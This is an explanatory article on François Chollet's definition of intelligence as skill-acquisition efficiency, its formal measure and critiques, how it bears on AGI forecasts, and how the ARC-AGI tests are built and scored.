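# Skill-acquisition efficiency and program search as requirements for general intelligence

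## What is Chollet's claim, and why would it affect when general AI arrives?

François Chollet is an artificial-intelligence researcher who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to measure how well a machine learns something new. While working at Google, he published the first of these tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), a paper that also proposed defining a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires new skills. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a contest offering a little over a million dollars for progress on the puzzles. An organisation of the same name now maintains the tests. Chollet has since started Ndea, a research lab trying to build the kind of system he thinks general intelligence requires.

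That kind of system combines deep learning, which underlies today's language models, with program search, in which a computer searches possible programs for one that fits a few given examples. Chollet's view affects forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive because many of them rest on the growth of computing power. If general intelligence also needs an idea that nobody has yet made to work, forecasters cannot work out the date from that growth alone.

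### How current systems learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. To train one, engineers feed it examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. Deep learning is this method applied to networks with many layers. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, after which it can reproduce grammar, facts and common patterns of argument and code. "Compute" is the amount of arithmetic that training uses. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its performance.

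After pretraining, developers often apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since 2024, AI companies have used this method to produce reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Running a finished model is called "inference". The weights normally stay fixed during inference, so whatever the model picks up from a user's request does not last beyond the conversation. Producing text takes computation, so a model that writes long chains of thought costs more to run. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), put the cost of one evaluation of OpenAI's flagship model on the newest ARC test at about $26,000.

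### The three parts of the thesis

Chollet makes claims about what intelligence is, what deep learning lacks, and when general AI will arrive. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill. A developer can raise a system's skill at almost any task by building in more knowledge or supplying more training data, so a high score is weak evidence of how the system would handle something unfamiliar. Chess is his example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general learning ability, and we can reasonably infer that they could learn other things too. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its designers may have done most of the learning for it. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* (2024), Chollet added an evolutionary argument. Many insects get by on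 behaviour fixed in their genes, and people could do the same if the world were static. But the world changes, so people need intelligence to handle situations that neither their own lives nor their ancestors' prepared them for.

Chollet wrote that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and that he wanted one that researchers could measure progress against. No experiment can refute a definition, but his still affects forecasts of when general AI will arrive, because it determines what would count as general AI.

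Chollet's claim about deep learning is empirical. He described language models to Patel as large stores of small solution patterns, from which a model retrieves one that fits the problem and applies it to the new values. His example was the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Language models of the time could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at a shift of nine, although the method is the same. Chollet took this as evidence that the models had stored particular cases and lacked the general procedure. He allowed that retrieval might be called a form of reasoning, but reserved a stronger sense of the word for assembling a new program from known parts when no stored one fits. Program search does this by trying combinations of basic operations until one reproduces the examples. Chollet proposed making search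 the outer structure and using neural networks to suggest where to look.

Patel doubted that people are so different. Children spend years drilling algebra before they can do calculus, and people don't call that memorization. He also noted that Google's Gemini 1.5 model could translate into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after it received a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet answered that the model had probably found a suitable template in its training data. Outsiders can't easily check that reply, and a sceptic could give it after almost any success. This difficulty explains why Chollet relied so heavily on puzzles that he had designed to have no close precedent.

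Chollet's claim about deep learning has a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest version is that scaling up pretraining will not produce general intelligence by itself. The evidence for this is fairly good. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, a report of one of his talks, language models grew enormously between 2019 and GPT-4.5, but their scores on the first ARC test rose to only about 10%, against more than 95% for people. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The ambitious version is that a general system needs program search as a distinct component. The survey does not support this version,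 since a person may doubt scaling and favour a different remedy.

A missing ingredient delays general intelligence only if it is hard to find. If several laboratories can add it within a year or two, the date barely changes. Patel reported that the most optimistic people he knew already agreed that scaling was insufficient. They expected reinforcement learning to supply the deliberate, step-by-step thinking that pretrained models lacked, and they considered this relatively straightforward. Chollet disagreed, calling accumulating memory the easy part and the machinery for deliberate reasoning the "very hard and unobvious part", though he agreed that later events would show who was right. The first reasoning models came out later the same year.

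### Which "general AI"?

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive are often forecasting different things. ARC Prize follows Chollet in defining AGI by learning, and currently describes it as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's charter, adopted in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls a similar definition, the ability to automate most economically valuable work, a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

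A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. With enough training data on every common occupation, it might do most paid work but still learn unfamiliar things slowly, while a system that learned as fast as a bright child might be unable to do any job on its first day. Chollet accepted the first possibility when Patel asked him to imagine a world in which AI had replaced all remote workers and was generating trillions of dollars. He said memorization could automate almost anything as long as the work did not change. When Patel asked whether most jobs are like that, Chollet answered "potentially" and granted that AI might automate many of them through memorization. His counterexample was software development. He thought developers constantly face new problems, and that an employer who had unknowingly hired a 2024 language model would probably notice on the first day.

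Others use the term even more loosely. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* contrasts this threshold with the charter's wording. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test. Unless stated otherwise, AGI here has ARC Prize's meaning.

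Transformative AI is a separate notion. Forecasters use the term for AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, however it learns. A system could be transformative because it has stored a very broad range of skills, or because it applies a few abilities at enormous scale.

Chollet's definition of intelligence therefore determines what AGI means only in ARC Prize's sense. His claim that deep learning lacks an ingredient applies directly to that kind of AGI, but it applies to OpenAI's version and to transformative AI only to the extent that valuable work requires quick adaptation to unfamiliar situations. Someone could agree with everything Chollet says about intelligence and still expect economic upheaval before AGI in his sense exists.

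### Forecasting from compute

A compute-based forecast predicts when there will be enough computation to train a system with the target ability. The forecaster first estimates how much computation the training would take, often by analogy with the human brain. Patel did a crude version of this in conversation, reasoning that the brain has something like 10 to 30 trillion synapses and the models of the day had fewer than a trillion parameters, so the models were at least ten times too small. The forecaster then projects how quickly the supply of computation will grow as companies spend more, chips improve and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. In the simplest case, if the requirement is R, the largest training run today uses C, and the effective supply multiplies by g each year, the wait in years is log(R/C) / log(g). For example, if the requirement is 1,000 times today's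 largest run and the supply grows tenfold every two years, the wait is six years. Because nobody knows R to within even a factor of a thousand, a careful forecaster uses a wide range of values and gets a probability distribution over dates.

The formula assumes that R is finite, meaning that some training method developers already have, or will reach by steady improvement, would produce the target ability given enough computation. Chollet denied this of pretraining in 2024. He granted that larger models acquire more skills, but held that their ability to generalize does not improve. On that view, a forecaster who extends the curve is measuring progress that does not lead to general AI. If he is right, general AI will arrive only once somebody has found the missing idea and there is enough computation to use it. The formula estimates only when there will be enough computation. If that takes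 six years but the idea takes fifteen to find, the formula's date will be nine years too early.

There are two good replies. First, computation helps researchers find ideas by letting them run more experiments, so the two dates are not independent. Second, a missing ingredient could bring the date forward. Program search can learn a rule from one or two examples where deep learning needs far more, and a hybrid with this advantage might need far less training computation than a brain comparison suggests. Chollet's argument alone therefore widens the range of plausible dates at both ends. The later dates people usually infer from it also depend on judging that the idea is hard to find.

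### The models that passed the tests

When ARC Prize opened in 2024, the evidence seemed to support Chollet. He told Patel that a language model scored about 1 or 2% on the puzzles unless its developers retrained it on the fly for each one. He doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted to tasks that were truly new to it.

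Two years later, in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both of the first two ARC tests but only 7.8% on the third, according to Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The third test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces static puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. Chollet said that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* suggested that the test might serve as an early warning of AGI.

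The rapid improvement took about five months. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% with software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. With the minimal interface that ARC Prize uses to compare all models on equal terms, it scored 62.7%, well short of saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best systems. With the reasoning-preserving software, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and the real world does not.

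ARC Prize found that Astra, in its working notes, condensed each game into compact symbolic rules in a shorthand it had invented, and used them to plan its moves. A defender of Chollet can take this as a sign that something like program search has appeared inside a language model, and that program search was necessary after all. A critic can reply that, if so, it came from the line of development that Chollet had called an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI. ARC Prize cannot see the hidden reasoning that accompanied the best scores, so the scores don't show which account is right.

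## What does it mean to define intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency?

Whether a model such as Astra is generally intelligent in ARC Prize's sense depends on what it means to learn "as efficiently as a human". Chollet's 2019 paper defines learning efficiency mathematically. Under its definition, a system is more intelligent the more skill it gains, over some range of tasks, from a given amount of built-in knowledge and practice. It gets extra credit when the test situations differ a lot from those it learned from.

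### Two ways to buy skill

Built-in knowledge and extra training data can each raise a score without making a system better at learning. For example, an engineer can build in knowledge by working out how to solve a type of IQ question and writing the method as code. The program will answer such questions correctly, but Chollet credits the intelligence to the engineer and considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

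Chollet illustrates the role of training data with a table that pairs each situation in a video game with a suitable action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and takes the same action. It can handle small variations, and how large they can be depends on its rule for judging similarity. Adding entries does not improve that rule. But if the game can generate unlimited practice, the table can grow until it covers nearly every situation in the game, and the program will play very well.

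OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after training on 45,000 years of play. It had learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people below champion level found reliable ways to win within days. Chollet concluded that skill at a task is no evidence of a system's intelligence unless the task itself consists of learning many new things.

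### Degrees of generalization

Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet distinguishes four degrees of it:

- None. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible position faces no uncertainty, so it has nothing to generalize to.
- Local generalization, or robustness. After learning from many labelled photographs of cats and dogs, an image classifier can label new photographs of cats and dogs.
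- Broad generalization, or flexibility. A system handles a wide family of related tasks, including situations that its makers did not foresee. One proposed test is to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
- Extreme generalization. A system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met. In 2019 the only examples were people and possibly some other animals.

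Chollet wrote in 2019 that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalization. Models can now write software, translate and work out the rules of unfamiliar games, which is reasonable evidence that they generalize broadly.

A situation can be new to a system but familiar to its developer. If an engineer studies a thousand photographs and writes fixed rules for classifying them, the program has never processed those photographs, but its success on them doesn't show how it would handle something unforeseen. Chollet's formula therefore uses "developer-aware" generalization, in which the situations are new to both the system and its developer.

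### Tasks, systems and skill programs

The formal definition treats skill as a property of a program and intelligence as a property of the system that produces the program. A skill program takes in a situation, such as a chess position, and returns a response, such as a move. In Chollet's example, the procedure that builds and trains a neural network for a game is the intelligent system, and the finished network is a skill program.

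A task supplies situations and scores the responses. Learning proceeds in a loop:

1. The task generates a situation.
2. The intelligent system, without seeing that situation, generates a skill program.
3. The skill program responds to the situation.
4. The task scores the response and returns some feedback, which may be partial or delayed.
5. The system updates itself using the feedback, and the task moves on to its next state.

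When training ends, the system generates a final skill program. This program then responds to a new series of situations, with a working memory but no further help from the system. Its skill is its average total score over all the series it could be given. Chollet freezes the program only to measure skill at one moment. A child keeps thinking and adapting during a school test, so in Chollet's terms the test would be further training without feedback.

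A curriculum is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training. For each task, the evaluator sets a threshold θ, above which a program counts as having solved the task, and a value ω for how much the task matters. A system's scope is the set of tasks that have some value and that the system can learn to the threshold with a suitable curriculum.

### Measuring knowledge and practice in the same unit

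Chollet needs a common unit to add up built-in knowledge and practice. He takes one from algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. He writes this length as H(s), where s is a string of ones and zeros. A string of a trillion zeros has a low H because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually can't be produced by a program much shorter than itself. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it is given t.

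Three quantities follow, each relative to the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold on a task T, written Sol. The first is the system's priors:

$$P^{\theta}_{IS,T}=\frac{H(Sol^{\theta}_T)-H(Sol^{\theta}_T\,|\,IS_{t=0})}{H(Sol^{\theta}_T)}$$

IS with the subscript t=0 is the intelligent system before training. The numerator is how much shorter the description of the solution becomes once that system is given. Priors of 0 mean that the system contains nothing relevant, and priors of 1 mean that it already contains the solution. Knowing a great deal of French history adds almost nothing to a system's priors on a geometric puzzle, because that knowledge is irrelevant to the solution.

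Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training and does not already have:

$$E^{\theta}_{IS,T,C}=\frac{1}{H(Sol^{\theta}_T)}\sum_{t}\left[H(Sol^{\theta}_T\,|\,IS_t)-H(Sol^{\theta}_T\,|\,IS_t,data_t)\right]$$

Here C is the curriculum, and data is the situation, response and feedback at step t. The sum runs over steps, so a slower learner accumulates more experience. If one system absorbs everything useful in the first ten steps and another needs a hundred, the formula counts ten steps for the first and a hundred for the second.

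Generalization difficulty compares the solution with TrainSol, the shortest program that performs optimally on the training situations:

$$GD^{\theta}_{IS,T,C}=\frac{H(Sol^{\theta}_T\,|\,TrainSol^{opt}_{T,C},IS_{t=0})}{H(Sol^{\theta}_T)}$$

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the simplest training program and the initial system leave unexplained. Chollet describes it in words as the share that those two things explain, but his formula gives the unexplained share. He must have intended the formula, because he says a task has zero difficulty when the simplest training program already suffices.

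An example from the paper shows how the simplest program that fits the training data can fail on new data. A learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right, but it is longer. Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that isn't needed to fit past data.

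### The formula

Chollet's formula is easier to read in two steps, with the labels for the system and the threshold left off the inner terms. The first step rates how efficiently the system learns task T from one curriculum C:

$$Q_{T,C}=\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}$$

The second step combines these ratings into the intelligence of the system over a scope of tasks:

$$I_{IS}=\mathrm{Avg}_{T}\left(\theta_T\,\omega_T\sum_{C\in Cur_T}Q_{T,C}\,P_C\right)$$

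The symbols, from the outside in, are:

- I is the intelligence of the system IS, and Avg is an average over every task T in the scope.
- ω is the value of the task and θ the threshold of skill on it.
- Cur is the set of curricula that bring this system to the threshold, and the large sigma adds up over every curriculum C in that set.
- P with the subscript C is the probability that a particular curriculum occurs. It is unrelated to priors, for which the paper uses the same letter.
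- GD, P and E in the fraction are the generalization difficulty, priors and experience defined above.

Since the sum includes only successful curricula, a system that reaches the threshold half the time gets half the credit. In a second version, Chollet replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach on each task.

Every quantity in the fraction is divided by H(Sol), so H(Sol) cancels. The numerator is then the number of bits of the solution that neither the simplest training program nor the initial system supplies. The denominator is the number of relevant bits the system started with or received.

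Suppose two systems learn the same task, both always reach the threshold, and ω times θ equals 1. Generalization difficulty is 0.8 and each system starts with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.7. The first scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 2 and the second scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 1, although they would be rated equal on final skill alone.

The first system reached the threshold with only 0.4 of the information in the shortest solution. This is possible because it may have succeeded with a different, longer program. A deterministic system that produced the shortest program would need priors and experience that added up to roughly 1 or more.

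Now suppose that the developer writes half of the solution into the first system. Its priors rise to 0.5, and generalization difficulty can be at most about 0.5, because only half of the solution is missing. Even if the system needs experience of only 0.1, its score is at most 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. It learns the task sooner than before but scores less than half as much, because the formula gives less credit for skill that the developer built in.

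### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Chollet was not the first to define intelligence with algorithmic information. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

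Here π is an agent, and μ is an environment that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which Chollet writes as H. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it earns rewards in only one fairly complex environment. A crude learner that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats them scores higher.

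Universal intelligence rewards fast learning because the agent has to find out from experience which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter note that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from past data, and that one could call a quick learner "data efficient". But the measure has no penalty for the knowledge an agent starts with or the computation it uses. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent would count as highly intelligent even if it relied on "an unfeasibly gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers", provided it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments. The same table would score close to zero under Chollet's formula because it would already contain the solutions, so its priors would be near 1 and its generalization difficulty near 0.

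The two definitions also treat simplicity differently. An intelligent person continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula that fits the same numbers gives 58. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents that prefer the simplest explanation do better on average. Chollet gives no credit for a task if the simplest program that fits the training data is good enough.

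Legg and Hutter want an intelligence scale that doesn't depend on any species, and they suggest that humans might not score much higher on it than some learning algorithms. Chollet thinks a scale must refer to a particular range of tasks, because human intelligence is specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which is a useful concept even though a fit person who can climb mountains and play basketball would not survive on Venus.

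Legg and Hutter's measure is more useful for finding out what a finished machine can do. Chollet's is better for predicting how the machine will handle tasks that nobody prepared it for, because it accounts for where the machine's current abilities came from.

### Can anyone compute the score?

Nobody can compute Chollet's formula exactly, because that requires finding the shortest program that produces a given output. One would have to test every shorter program, but some of them run forever, and no general method can identify which. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) raises this difficulty, known as the halting problem, against universal intelligence. The paper suggests a substitute called the Speed Prior, which favours environments that a computer can simulate quickly over those with the shortest descriptions.

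Legg and Hutter's reply also works for Chollet. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, even though nobody can test for every regularity. If they defined it by a fixed list of tests, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer an exact definition with approximate tests. Legg and Veness later developed such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Chollet likewise expected researchers to use a computable approximation of his formula, and offered the ARC puzzles as a practical stand-in.

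Chollet also gave a rule for comparing two systems without a formula. If both can learn the same tasks and have similar priors, the more intelligent system is the one that reaches a fixed level of skill with less experience. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that comparing intelligence is more basic than measuring it, since two systems may be comparable even if no natural unit exists. Chollet's rule ranks systems without needing such a unit.

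The unit has a flaw that better approximation won't fix. H depends on the programming language, or reference machine, used to write the programs. Changing the machine alters H by at most a constant, which does not matter for very long programs but can exceed the length of a short one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, with the right choice of reference machine, an agent's universal intelligence score can depend almost entirely on its performance in any single environment you choose. Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only simple reference machines and admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution. Chollet has the same problem because he assumes one fixed machine. I would have a hard time giving a score of 2 any absolute meaning. In practice, the formula is useful as a list of what to hold constant in a comparison.

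### Human tasks and human priors

The evaluator chooses ω, the value placed on each task, and Chollet recommends giving no value to tasks outside human experience. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that this makes the definition anthropocentric. Chollet accepts that it is anthropocentric and considers this necessary. The formula allows other scopes, but the same system would then get a different score, so any claim about its intelligence has to state the scope.

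*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way of judging claims about AGI, points out that a definition built around one class of abstract puzzles may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. This is a fair objection to any particular test. The formula averages over a whole scope of tasks, so a good score on one kind of puzzle is evidence of general intelligence only if it predicts success on other tasks. Chollet wanted test designers to establish that link by experiment.

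Chen also argues that the definition conflicts with ordinary usage, because children learn some things faster than adults and intelligence would therefore have to decline with age. The formula does tend to score adults lower, because it counts the relevant knowledge they bring to a task as priors. Psychologists separate fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person has built up. Chollet's definition covers the fluid kind and leaves out much of what people admire in an experienced adult. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) sensibly holds that efficient skill acquisition is surely one manifestation of intelligence, but probably not all of it.

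Chen also objects that learning curves can cross. One student may be quicker up to 90% of full mastery and another quicker after that, so neither is simply the more efficient learner. The threshold θ settles any given comparison, but the evaluator chooses θ, and two systems may rank in the opposite order at 80% than at 99%.

### Computation, energy and time

Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system uses information. A system that tried a billion candidate programs for every puzzle would score as well as one that found the answer on its tenth attempt, provided that both reached the same skill from the same priors and experience. He notes that the definition leaves out time, energy, the risks a system takes while learning, and the computation needed to produce and run a skill program. He considers information the most useful focus for research and says that others could add terms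 for the rest.

Legg and Hutter defend leaving resources out of the definition of intelligence altogether. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just for having a smaller brain. Wang instead defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which makes coping with scarcity part of intelligence. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls this definition highly compact.

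The omission matters for forecasts because a system could score very well on Chollet's formula and still be too slow or expensive to use. Even a machine that fully met his definition might have little effect until computation became cheaper.

### Does pretraining count as priors or as experience?

Chollet's set-up assumes that a system starts each task in a blank state, with only its built-in priors. That fits a program that researchers write and then train on one game. A large language model, however, has already learned from its pretraining text when a user gives it a new puzzle and three examples. The examples are clearly experience, but the formula does not determine whether the text counts as priors or experience, because the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

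Pretraining counts as priors if the intelligent system is the finished model, because it took place before the task began, and as experience if the system is the untrained network together with its training procedure. Chollet's example of a neural network supports the second reading, since he treats the training procedure as the intelligent system and the trained network as its product. But a model that works out a new rule from examples in its prompt is also doing what he says an intelligent system does.

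A third possibility is that pretraining should not count against a model at all. Chollet says that built-in strategies for learning are part of intelligence itself, and that only prior knowledge about the world should count against a system. By this reasoning, pretraining should not count if it mainly taught the model how to learn from a few examples. The formula can't separate the two kinds of prior, because its term for priors includes any information that helps with the solution. Chollet concedes that the boundary between them is partly subjective.

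The choice can change the result greatly. In this example, again with invented numbers, a model solves an unfamiliar puzzle with a generalization difficulty of 0.4, which is held constant for simplicity. The examples in the prompt supply experience of 0.2. Pretraining supplied half of the relevant information, and the network needed ten exposures to learn it.

| How to count pretraining | Priors | Experience | Score |
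|---|---|---|---|
| As a way of learning, free of charge | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| As priors | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| As experience | 0 | 5.2 | 0.08 |

The last row is so low because priors can't exceed 1, while a slow learner's experience has no upper limit. One person can therefore call the model a brilliant learner and another a very poor one, even though they agree about everything it did.

The same difficulty arises with living things. Humans learn language far faster than chimpanzees do, but *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) notes that anyone who believes humans are born with a strong prior for language should be less impressed by this. Defenders of language models can go further and argue that evolution was humanity's pretraining. Chollet's paper partly answers this by arguing that evolution passes very little information into DNA, and only about features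 of the world that stay stable for a long time, so people can't inherit vast amounts of specifically human knowledge. Still, the formula counts only relevant information, and a small inheritance may be highly relevant to tasks that suit human minds.

In practice, test designers can avoid the problem by choosing tasks on which pretraining gives little direct help. If almost none of the pretraining text is relevant to a puzzle, the three ways of counting give nearly the same score. Chollet therefore wanted test tasks to be unknown to developers in advance and to require only Core Knowledge, the basic notions of objects, number, geometry and goals that people have from infancy. He also advised against tasks for which developers can generate new examples at will, since a model trained on thousands of close copies already has the relevant information.

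## How do the ARC tests measure learning efficiency?

The ARC tests approximate Chollet's measure by fixing the amount of experience a test-taker receives or by counting it. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, every test-taker sees the same few examples of each puzzle, and the score is the share of puzzles it solves. In ARC-AGI-3, the test-taker gathers its own experience by playing a game, and extra moves lower its score.

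### One puzzle from start to finish

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each ARC-AGI-1 task contains a few pairs of coloured grids. Each pair has an input and an output, and one unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver then has to draw the output for a new input.

In one task from Chollet's 2019 paper, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A simplified version, with invented grids, might have these three examples:

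1. A red square sits to the left of a blue square, with three empty columns between them. In the output, the red square has moved three columns to the right and touches the blue one.
2. The red square sits above the blue square, with two empty rows between them. In the output, it has moved down two rows.
3. The red square sits to the right of the blue square, with five empty columns between them. In the output, it has moved five columns to the left.

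The first example fits many rules, such as "move red three columns to the right" and "move red to the right until it hits something". The second example rules out both. After the third, the natural rule is that red moves straight towards blue until it touches it, while blue stays still.

The test input is a larger grid in which a red L-shape lies below the blue square, with four empty rows between them. The solver has to move the L up four rows without changing its shape or anything else in the grid. No example showed upward movement, so a program with a separate instruction for each of the three directions shown would fit every example and still fail the test.

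Other tasks in the paper involve completing a symmetrical pattern, removing stray cells from a picture, or finding the object that appears most often. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells and use up to ten colours. A task has 3.3 examples on average. The solver chooses the size of the output grid and fills in every cell. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, because a task might be slightly ambiguous or a person might make a mistake filling in the cells. The solver learned only whether each attempt was right. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) allows both people and machines two attempts.

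### Core Knowledge

The red and blue puzzle requires the ideas of an object, a direction and contact, but no language or schooling. Chollet wanted every ARC task to be like this. He took the permitted ideas from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of Core Knowledge. His list has four parts:

- Objects. Neighbouring cells or cells of the same colour can form an object, which continues to exist when something covers part of it and can affect other objects by touching them.
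- Goals. A solver can often treat the input and output as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding its way around obstacles to a target.
- Number. Tasks involve counting, sorting, comparing, and simple addition and subtraction, with quantities below about ten.
- Geometry and topology. This covers lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, changes of scale, and the difference between inside and outside.

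ARC Prize gives English as an example of what the tests should leave out. A puzzle written in English would penalize a machine that had not trained on a lot of English text, or a person who did not speak the language. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that the exact content of innate human knowledge was an open problem and that ARC might not capture it correctly.

### Hidden tasks

ARC Prize publishes some tasks and withholds others so that the test is new to both systems and their developers. Its testing policy divides the withheld tasks into a semi-private set and a private set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which requires sending the tasks to the companies' servers. The companies must agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time. It uses the private set to rank contest entries, and only a few trusted parties have access to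 that set.

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 for training, 400 for evaluation | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 for training, 120 for evaluation | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

Scores on hidden tasks can leak information about the tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that contests from 2020 to 2024 reused the same 100 private tasks and revealed roughly 10,000 scores on them. An entrant who changes a program and sees its score rise learns a little about the tasks. After thousands of such changes, a program may suit those 100 tasks better than new ones.

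### What ARC-AGI-2 added

ARC-AGI-1 had two further weaknesses. Almost half of the test rewarded computing power, since entrants in the 2020 contest together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by having a computer try huge numbers of simple programs. It also couldn't distinguish well between able people, because they could solve over 97% of the tasks without much effort.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but drops from its evaluation sets every task that entrants solved in 2020. ARC Prize released it in March 2025 with tasks that make four new demands:

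- Several rules at once. In one task, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured shapes and fits each into the hole that matches it.
- Rules that apply in steps. The position of each object may depend on where the previous one landed, so the solver can't place the last object without working through the others.
- Rules that depend on context. Something elsewhere in the grid determines how to apply the rule.
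- Symbols. Some marks stand for something else. For instance, a strip of paired colours in a corner might be a key that tells the solver how to repaint the shapes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* reports that AI systems would check such marks for symmetry but fail to treat them as having a meaning.

ARC-AGI-2 tasks take people longer than those in the first version. Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.7 minutes per task, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives about 5 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for a task in the first version. Either figure implies that ARC-AGI-2 demands deliberate thought.

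### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-2 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each task, not that people averaged 100%. For ARC-AGI-1, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private tasks, scoring 97% and 98% individually and 100% together.

To calibrate ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues recruited 407 people, who worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions. A task could stay in the pool only if at least two participants solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives the average score as 60%, one of several figures for human performance that the study supports.

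| What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks that at least two people solved, after selection | 100% |
| Successful tries on all candidate test grids, before selection | 62% |
| Successful tries on test grids, after selection | 66% |
| Success rate grouped by task, after selection | 75% |
| Average human score, according to Epoch AI | 60% |

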